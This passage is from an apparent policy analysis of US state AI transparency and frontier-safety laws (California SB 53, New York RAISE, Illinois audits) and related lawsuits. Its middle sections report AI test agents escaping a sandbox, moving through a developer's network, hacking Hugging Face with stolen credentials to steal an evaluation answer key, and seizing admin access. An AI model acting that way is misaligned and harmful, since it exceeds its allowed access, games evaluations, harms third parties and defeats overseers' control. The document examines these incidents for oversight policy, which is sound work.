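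The state's reasons for wanting the information raise a similar problem. On appeal, xAI dismisses them as "consumer curiosity", according to *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (MLex, 2026). Concern about discrimination would be a stronger reason, and *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the state now argues that the summaries help people see where biases might come from. But xAI had already claimed that concern about bias made the law politically controversial and therefore subject to strict review. Bernal rejected this claim because the statute doesn't mention bias, and the state's new emphasis gives xAI a chance to raise it again.

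The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled as of November 28. Developers still have to publish their summaries, and the trial court has paused its part of the case.

According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, people who care little about training data are following the appeal because a broad ruling for xAI could undermine the frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois. The advocates Transformer interviewed thought this unlikely. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's brief in the case, which supports light judicial review of rules that require companies to disclose accurate information about commercial products. The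 institute usually defends free speech against the government, so its support may be somewhat persuasive.

### A ratio, a summary and a risk judgment

The courts have not yet decided how this doctrine applies to most AI disclosures, but two California climate laws offer a comparison. One requires large companies to publish their greenhouse-gas emissions, and the other requires them to report the financial risks they face from climate change. According to the law firm FBT Gibbons, a trial court treated the emissions figures as factual disclosures under *Zauderer* but applied intermediate review to the risk reports, which involve more judgment. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit suspended the risk-report law during an appeal and let the emissions law proceed (FBT Gibbons; Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted*, 2025).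 The order was temporary and did not decide whether either law is valid.

New York City's impact ratio resembles the emissions figures. It is calculated from recorded decisions, so courts would probably review the requirement to publish it lightly. An employer might object that a ratio of 0.7 makes the employer look discriminatory, although the law treats the number only as evidence. But the employer can publish its explanation beside the ratio. A law that made the employer write "this tool is biased against women" would be much harder to defend. The publication requirement would also be at risk if courts accepted xAI's argument about bias, because the ratio measures a difference between groups, which AB 2013's summaries do not.

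A training-data summary also covers mostly factual matters, such as whether a developer licensed a dataset. How the data "further the intended purpose" of a system is more open to interpretation, and the statute's list of topics is explicitly incomplete, which is probably what worried Judge Forrest.

A published risk judgment is the most open of the three to a compelled-speech challenge. A developer that calls its model unlikely to help anyone start an epidemic is relying on its choice of tests, its guesses about attackers and its view of how much risk is acceptable. Experts disagree about all of these. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The companies could choose their own policies, but the court thought the state was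 probably making them express opinions on controversial subjects. A developer could argue the same about a required assessment of catastrophic risk, although a judgment about its own product's safety is closer to ordinary commercial information.

Legislators could reduce this danger by requiring developers to disclose only facts, such as who tested the model, which tests they ran, what they found and whether the developer released the model anyway. The public would lose little information about hiring tools, because the facts include the selection rates. For catastrophic risk, there are usually no failures to count, and the developer's judgment is a large part of what the public needs to know. The First Amendment is therefore a bigger obstacle to disclosure about catastrophic risk than about discrimination.

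### What to publish and what to keep from the public

Some information is worth keeping secret even if a state may lawfully demand it. xAI argues that a partial list of sources could tell rivals which data to collect. The Supreme Court has recognized trade secrets as property, and Sokhansanj explains that compensation depends partly on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the secrets. It helps xAI that AB 2013 covers models released as far back as 2022, two years before the state enacted it. A developer that builds a model today already knows about the law, so it has less reason to expect confidentiality.

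Security is a separate reason for secrecy, because publishing a weakness in a model's safeguards can help attackers until the developer fixes it. Publishing the results of bias tests rarely creates this problem.

As with audit reports, the usual compromise is to give the regulator a full version and the public a redacted one. California's frontier law lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. Sokhansanj calls this a safety valve because it also makes a claim for compensation less likely to succeed. Requirements to report to a regulator may also be easier to defend against free-speech challenges. Bernal distinguished them from requirements to inform the public directly, which courts in the Ninth Circuit generally review strictly unless the speech is commercial.

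Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly move disclosure out of public view. The developer usually decides first what to remove from the public version, and it can label an embarrassing result a trade secret as easily as a valuable one. Readers of that version can't tell the difference, but a regulator can if it receives the full version and has staff to compare the two. The regulator also needs the power to make the developer restore what it had no good reason to remove.

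## California's and New York's frontier laws: published safety plans without a required audit

California and New York require large frontier developers to publish their judgments of how likely a model is to contribute to a disaster and whether they have done enough to reduce that risk. Requirements to publish such judgments are the hardest to defend against a compelled-speech challenge. Neither state requires an outsider to check the judgments, although California came close in 2024.

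### From SB 1047 to "trust but verify"

That year the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year starting in 2026. The auditor would have checked whether the developer was meeting the bill's safety requirements, assessed its internal controls, and signed a report listing any violations. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of the report, and the attorney general could have requested the unredacted one.

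OpenAI and other large technology companies fought the bill, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". This objection was not about audits, and the law he signed a year later also covers only the largest models.

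After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a better approach. Their final report, published in June 2025, proposed "trust but verify". The state would trust developers to design their own precautions, require them to disclose the evidence behind those precautions, and give government bodies the means to check the disclosures. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, sought to put the report into law. A California State Assembly analysis called the bill "much narrower" than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

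### Which companies and which disasters

The statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total, so a developer can cross the threshold by continuing to train an older model. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 35 trillion tokens would take about 1.05 × 10^26 operations, by the formula given earlier for the EU threshold.

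Most of the duties fall only on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue is easy to check but a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. A start-up could raise billions of dollars and train a frontier model before it had sold much. It would have to publish some basic facts about the model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it would not have to publish a safety plan. The act also sets no fines for smaller developers.

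A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
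- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition leaves out information that people could easily find elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and falls in share prices. It also leaves out harm that accumulates across separate incidents, such as the $2 billion in losses that would result if a model helped a thousand criminals steal $2 million each.

### A plan the developer writes and must then follow

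Each large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework and review it every year. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including the level of capability it would consider dangerous, what it does when a model reaches that level, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it handles the risks of using its models internally.

The statute lists ten topics that a company's safety plan must address, but it doesn't dictate what the plan says about them. One topic is the use of outside assessors, which is about all that remains of SB 1047's audit requirement. A company must describe its approach to outside assessment, but the statute doesn't require that approach to be ambitious.

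A company must comply with the framework it publishes. If a developer promises that outside experts will test every model for a month before release, then cuts the test to a week to meet a deadline, it has broken the law and could owe up to $1 million. A developer that promises only to "consider external input where appropriate" has probably broken nothing if it never consults anybody. Vague plans are therefore legally safer. Publication discourages vagueness to some extent because customers and journalists can compare plans, and the EU's Code of Practice also asks its signatories for a framework. But a company can change an inconvenient promise as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

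SB 53 does not prevent developers from retreating from their safety promises. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development if their models crossed certain lines.

When a large frontier developer releases a new or substantially changed model, it must also publish a transparency report. The report summarizes the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far third-party evaluators took part. The company can lawfully report that none did. It can put all this in a system card, as most large developers were already doing. If it removes something to protect trade secrets or security, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, though it doesn't have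 to send that version to anyone.

A company needs no transparency report for a model it uses only internally. Instead, it sends a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates responses to earthquakes and wildfires. Summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the company chooses. They are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

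Employees may be the state's best source of information about such models. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against staff who warn the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whoever uses it monthly updates. These protections cover only employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

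Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum is 0.2% of that revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. The EU can fine a developer 3% of its turnover.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature first passed was tougher than California's law. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that it allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to changes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls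 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Law firms give conflicting summaries of New York's RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a threshold of 100 deaths, compared with California's 50, and says the act covers companies that spend more than $100 million on computing. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the two states define catastrophic risk the same way, and Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says their computing and revenue thresholds are also the same.

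New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, repeals the original article and replaces it with one that uses California's figures for casualties, damage, computing operations and revenue. The December 2025 figures come from the older text. The framework and the transparency report also cover the same topics in both states, though New York requires the framework to describe them "in detail".

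The remaining differences are mostly about supervision.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
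| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or as the developer decides | Every three months, or as the developer and the office agree |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No |

New York's shorter deadline matters if officials can still do something about an incident, such as warning other companies that a model has stolen their passwords. After California's 15 days, it would usually be too late for that. In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

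The New York office may prove more important than the deadline. Large frontier developers will fund it, so it won't compete with wildfire response for money, and each must file a statement with it every two years to operate a frontier model in the state. The office can also write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. California's emergency office has no comparable general power under SB 53.

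### Two complaints that OpenAI broke its own framework

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in its safety plan, the Preparedness Framework. At that level, the plan calls for safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

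OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, which this one lacked. It admitted that the plan's wording was ambiguous. It also said it had no definitive way to measure this autonomy and had relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgment. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity.

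OpenAI had written the rule, tested the model and interpreted both the rule and the results. A court could disagree with its interpretation. The act excuses a misleading statement made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for a company that breaks its own framework. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign a risk tier from one to three in each category. The tier determines which precautions OpenAI takes. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a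 tier for any of them.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which remained "the foundation" of its approach, and it described the newer document as explaining how its practices fit the regulations. This reply is reasonable for cybersecurity, where OpenAI had assessed Astra under the older plan and published the alarming result. It is weaker for loss of control, because the Midas Project says the older plan includes no assessment of that risk. If a court treated each of the three releases as one violation, the penalty could reach $3 million.

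Both complaints show that outsiders can check a company's conduct against its published plan. The Midas Project did not need access to OpenAI's models because it only had to compare a promise with a system card. Outsiders can find a missing risk tier this way, but they cannot tell whether a published tier is wrong.

### The escaped agents

By September, there had already been a real case of loss of control. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. According to KQED, the models worked in a "sandbox", an isolated environment that could connect to the outside only through a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's research network and reached the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers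 share open-source models and data, might have the answers to the test, and broke into it using stolen credentials and other methods.

According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state alleges in its later lawsuit that around 1,200 agents took part in a message board, that some 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, and that they took about 17,600 separate actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face stopped the attack itself. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

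Other developers then looked for similar cases. Anthropic searched more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked into three organizations, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Meta also disclosed breakouts. The UK AI Security Institute found more examples involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. Nobody had told those models to stay off the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

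An audit that relies on samples could easily miss incidents as rare as those in Anthropic's figures. If the three incidents occurred in one run each, about one run in 47,000 had an incident. A reviewer who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have about a 98% chance of missing all three.

### Was a report due?

SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident", which means one of these:

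- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

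The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and, as far as anyone has reported, caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so the first three don't apply. The state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The fourth kind requires no injury, and whether it applies here is less clear than that answer suggests. KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statutory exception covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer and evade controls. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, and the models were not supposed to leave the test environment. It is harder to tell whether they deceived OpenAI or merely got past its defenses. In an August letter from several states, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) wrote that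 the agent wanted to steal an answer key to cheat on its own safety evaluation. That sounds like deception, but cheating on a test is not obviously a way to subvert "controls or monitoring". The developer is the first to decide whether it must report, and it could conclude in good faith that it need not.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI filed a report under SB 53. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. New York's shorter deadline would have made no difference, because the state defines a critical safety incident the same way California does.

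Even if a report had been mandatory, the public would have learned very little from it. SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous, combined information, starting in January 2027. People learned about the attack because the victim described it on its website on July 16, and OpenAI came forward some days later. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed their cases voluntarily. California law requires more publicity for an ordinary data breach, which the hacked company must disclose.

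The current definition of a reportable incident mostly covers events that have already caused injury. There are good reasons to keep it narrow. Models misbehave constantly in tests because testers provoke them, and an agency that received a report of every attempted escape would soon stop reading them. Mandatory reports could also discourage revealing tests, as a very narrow research exemption could in the EU. But a model entering another organization's computers without permission is a rare and clearly defined event, and it is no less of a warning when the victim is a software company rather than a hospital.

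In August, OpenAI asked for a change to SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to make developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose its confidential information. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems and thinks such rules could become a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller competitors. This objection would be serious if the duty applied to start-ups, but it is much weaker if the duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

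OpenAI's wording has a different weakness, which is that it might leave out incidents that involve no third party. The state says that swarms of OpenAI's agents also attacked the company's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems. The definition might not cover this incident, although agents with that access could perhaps interfere with the company's attempts to monitor them.

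### The attorney general's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attacks. The cover page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. As of early December, Bonta does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53 against any developer.

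The complaint says that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its models under strict control and constant oversight. It says that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources. It also says OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026), an account by the local outlet Focal News, says the company had disclosed only 28 of these incidents. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

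Bonta probably chose the older laws for their remedies. SB 53 provides for penalties after the fact, while the older laws let him ask a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up profits. Penalties under the older laws are $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so it would take 400 violations to match the highest SB 53 penalty for one. The number of violations could be large if the court counts every misleading statement or every victim as a separate violation.

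OpenAI's published plan still matters to the case because the complaint, Headwaters Wire reports, accuses the company of failing to carry out the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for. A published plan gives the state specific commitments to compare with a developer's conduct, even in a lawsuit under another law.

Getting the evidence has been harder. Bonta served a subpoena on September 30. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the complaint as saying that the subpoena produced publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. This is only the state's side. But if a subpoena from the attorney general produces so little, the confidential summaries that companies write for the emergency office are unlikely to contain much that the companies would rather hide.

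### Evidence first, or companies grading themselves

The most developed defense of California's approach is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that regulates AI too early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to reduce the dilemma by making developers, who have most of the technical knowledge, produce evidence that lawmakers can use later. The report's many contributors know the subject well but are not disinterested. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the 2025 expert report and now works at Anthropic, and another has joined the state office that receives the incident reports.

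The American Enterprise Institute regards mandated transparency as the right starting point and says such transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex supports this. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety plan risked bad press, and now it also risks a penalty.

Critics reply that the companies still choose the standard. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". He had earlier said that SB 53 sets a very low floor, since companies can adopt any plan they like and change it when they need to, as long as they don't lie about it. Google's privacy assessment had the same weakness.

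The events of 2026 pose a problem for the evidence-first argument on its own terms. The year's most important evidence about loss of control came from a victim, voluntary disclosures and the attorney general's questions. By the state's reading, SB 53's reporting rule did not require OpenAI to say anything about the Hugging Face attack. The first annual summary of incidents is due in January and may contain little. The Carnegie report acknowledges part of the problem, recommending that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

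Verification is the less developed part of SB 53's "trust but verify" approach. The law requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the incident reports it receives, but gives it no power to enter a company, test a model or demand the records behind a summary. The attorney general can investigate, but usually does so after something has gone wrong.

It is uncertain whether SB 1047's auditor would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. The agents exploited a flaw nobody knew about, and the first yearly audit might not have been finished by July. But an auditor assessing internal controls could have asked who was watching the tests and how quickly they would notice an escape. According to Johnson, METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. Experts told Axios that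 the incidents resulted from preventable weaknesses in the test environments (*Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, 2026). A competent outsider could have found some of those weaknesses without predicting the attack, which is a good argument for the audits that Illinois has since decided to require.

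## Illinois: the first required audits of frontier developers

On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. No other US law does this. The act otherwise resembles California's and New York's laws, with the same definitions and much the same rules on frameworks, transparency reports and incidents.

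The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, when large frontier developers must register with the state's emergency management agency. Starting January 1, 2028, they must also publish a framework and hire an auditor. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date, by passing the $500 million revenue threshold, has 90 days before the audit requirement applies. For example, one whose revenue first passes that threshold in 2028 becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2029, and needs an auditor from April.

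### One audit from start to finish

The developer first has to find an auditor, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit, but it can't make the payment or its amount depend on the result. The act does not define "financial interest", which clearly covers shares but may not cover a consulting contract like the one Arthur Andersen had with Enron.

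The auditor also needs "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of candidates at first, because financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Illinois doesn't license these auditors, so the developer is the first to judge whether a candidate qualifies.

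The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer can impose security rules to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. For example, it can make the auditor read documents on its premises and forbid note-taking or copying.

These limits make sense for a list of ways to defeat a model's safeguards, which a thief could take from the auditor as easily as from the developer. But an auditor without notes would struggle to show later how it reached its conclusion, and nobody else could check its work. The act also refers only to "materials", not to interviews with staff or tests of a model. An auditor that wants to test the model by attacking it would have to persuade the developer that this is reasonably necessary.

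The auditor then writes a report with seven parts:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the part of the act under audit
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the developer has put senior people in charge and given them enough authority
- a list of the people who worked on the audit
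- how the auditor manages conflicts of interest, and any that its staff have
- the method of the audit and the kind of information the auditor reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The developer then has 30 days to post a short summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report on its website. It must keep the full version for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. An auditor hired in January 2028 would also have almost no record of compliance to examine, because the framework requirement only starts that month. The first reports may therefore not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

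### Officials get the redacted copy

In Illinois, regulators receive the same redacted report as the public, although regulators usually get a full one. The developer must send the redacted version to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Both can also request access to the report, but the act makes this access "subject to the redactions" too. As in California, the developer can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

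Another section of the act exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the agency or the attorney general from public records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to have some. The attorney general could probably demand one during an investigation, but would first need a reason to open one, and the developer may have redacted the passage that would have provided it. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let the attorney general request the full report.

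### Penalties and the federal substitute

The Illinois law has the same maximum penalties as New York's, $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for them. A developer can face a penalty for skipping the audit, failing to publish the report, failing to report a critical safety incident, making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or not following its own framework. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that developers run a trial audit before the requirement starts, so they can fix problems first.

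An unfavorable audit is not a violation, but it could help the attorney general find one. The law firm Cooley (2026) warns developers that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. The act sets no penalty for an auditor that does careless work. Skipping the audit may be cheaper than paying for a good one, if Maurice Chiodo is right that the audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. But the developer's customers and investors would know it was breaking the law.

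Developers can also comply by meeting a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the emergency management agency has designated as substantially equivalent to the act or stricter. A developer that chooses this route must declare it, and failing to meet the federal standard then violates Illinois law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) points out that, unlike in California and New York, the federal standard must itself require independent audits. A federal law that required only disclosure would therefore not qualify, although Congress could still override the Illinois law. The audits that six companies promised the White House in December would not qualify either, because they are voluntary.

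### Following a plan and being safe

The auditor examines compliance with only one section of the act, which covers frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk assessments and misleading statements. Latham & Watkins describe the audit as covering the whole act, but its text is narrower. Incident reports and whistleblower protections are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether a developer reported every incident it should have. (Oddly, a federal substitute would have to include audits of incident reporting.)

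Most of the work in that section will be comparing the developer's conduct with its own framework. Suppose two developers each release five models in a year.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Promise in its framework | It may consult outside experts where appropriate | Outside experts will test every model for 30 days |
| What it did | Consulted nobody | Tested four models for 30 days and one for 20 |
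| Likely result of the audit | Substantial compliance, no deviations | Substantial compliance, one deviation |
| Possible penalty | None | Up to $1 million |

Company A gets the cleaner audit report even though none of its models had any outside testing, while Company B's least tested model had 20 days. The act allows Company B to avoid the problem next year by lowering its promise to 15 days and publishing a justification. Annual audits could therefore strengthen the incentive to write vague frameworks, since an auditor is much more likely than a journalist to notice a broken promise.

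Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, helped shape the bill and acknowledges this. In WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026), he describes a company that does everything its framework promises and still releases a risky model. As a next step, he wants outside evaluators to judge the risk itself.

The auditor can criticize Company A on some grounds. The framework must describe the developer's approach to outside assessment, and an auditor could conclude that a sentence beginning "we may" does not describe an approach. When assessing internal controls, the auditor could find that nobody at Company A has the authority to stop a release. The audited section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Company A has announced that its model could not help anyone make a weapon, the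 auditor can ask for the evidence, which brings the auditor close to judging safety. However, the act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a cautious auditor may accept any honest test.

An audit of this kind would also have helped in the dispute over whether OpenAI's safety plan required certain safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project had only the published documents, but an auditor could have read internal drafts and emails to find out how OpenAI's staff understood the rule before the release.

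A good reason not to make auditors certify that a model is safe is that testers can seldom measure the chance of a catastrophe, so a certificate would mostly record one firm's opinion. Auditors can already check whether a developer has kept its promises, but the public could easily mistake a clean compliance report for a finding that the model is safe.

### The vote and the objections

Audits were the most disputed part of the bill, which passed the Senate 52–5 on May 21, 2026, and the House 110–0 six days later, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Schweikert's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (2026) reports that when a Senate committee discussed the first version on May 13, the Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor. Amendments then specified who could do an audit and what it should include. They also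 protected confidential information and postponed the main duties from 2027 to 2028, and Curran became a chief co-sponsor.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Anthropic had asked for amendments, as had the emergency management agency, Secure AI and Senate Republicans. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that states can create a national standard by passing laws that mirror one another, though Illinois did not quite do that because it added the audit. The two companies had less to fear from the bill than a newcomer would, because they already publish frameworks and employ people who can deal with auditors.

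Trade groups asked Governor Pritzker to veto the bill. NetChoice (2026), which represents technology companies, wrote that the bill required "generally accepted auditing standards" that don't exist for frontier model safety. It said developers would have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk penalties of up to $3 million, and asked Pritzker to at least remove the audit clause. In *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), CCIA, another trade association, asked Illinois to copy Virginia, which had ordered a study of whether independent verification is feasible. The study will examine whether objective measures of AI risk exist and whether the state could license the organizations that use them.

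TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that private companies would have to make "highly subjective determinations". The head of Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google and Amazon, complained in WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* that developers would have to expose sensitive systems. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups, called audits an "expensive requirement" for companies without lawyers. That complaint is weak because companies with less than $500 million in revenue don't need an audit.

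*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the requirement will encourage people to develop standards. It adds that the audit is modest, since it checks whether a developer follows its own framework, not how good its safeguards are. The framework therefore supplies most of the criteria, and an auditor can use ordinary methods. If a framework requires two executives to approve every release, for example, the auditor can look for the two approvals.

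The trade groups have a better case on internal controls. The auditor must assess them in detail, and nobody has settled what good controls at a frontier developer look like. There is also some reason to doubt that demand for audits will produce good standards. New York City's hiring law created a market for bias audits, and some auditors sold audits based on random scores. A study like Virginia's might help prevent this, but researchers can't observe how audits of frontier developers fail until auditors have done a few. Illinois could have required audits and studied the first few before attaching penalties, but neither side appears to have proposed this.

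The audit is modest, which is a good answer to the trade groups but also limits what the public can gain from it. NYU Stern acknowledges this limit and wants other states to set substantive standards for what an adequate framework contains. It also warns that auditors can't meaningfully check promises such as "we may also solicit external expert input".

### Europe's audits of online platforms

The closest precedent is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search, to commission an independent audit every year. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, explains that people had long called for a way to verify platforms' data because they doubted its reliability. Illinois has added audits to self-reported safety information for much the same reason.

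The platforms must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which in the DSA include risks to fundamental rights, public debate and public health. As in Illinois, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor reviews the company's own account of its risks, and the company publishes the report. But the DSA covers much more. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations in the first round of audits.

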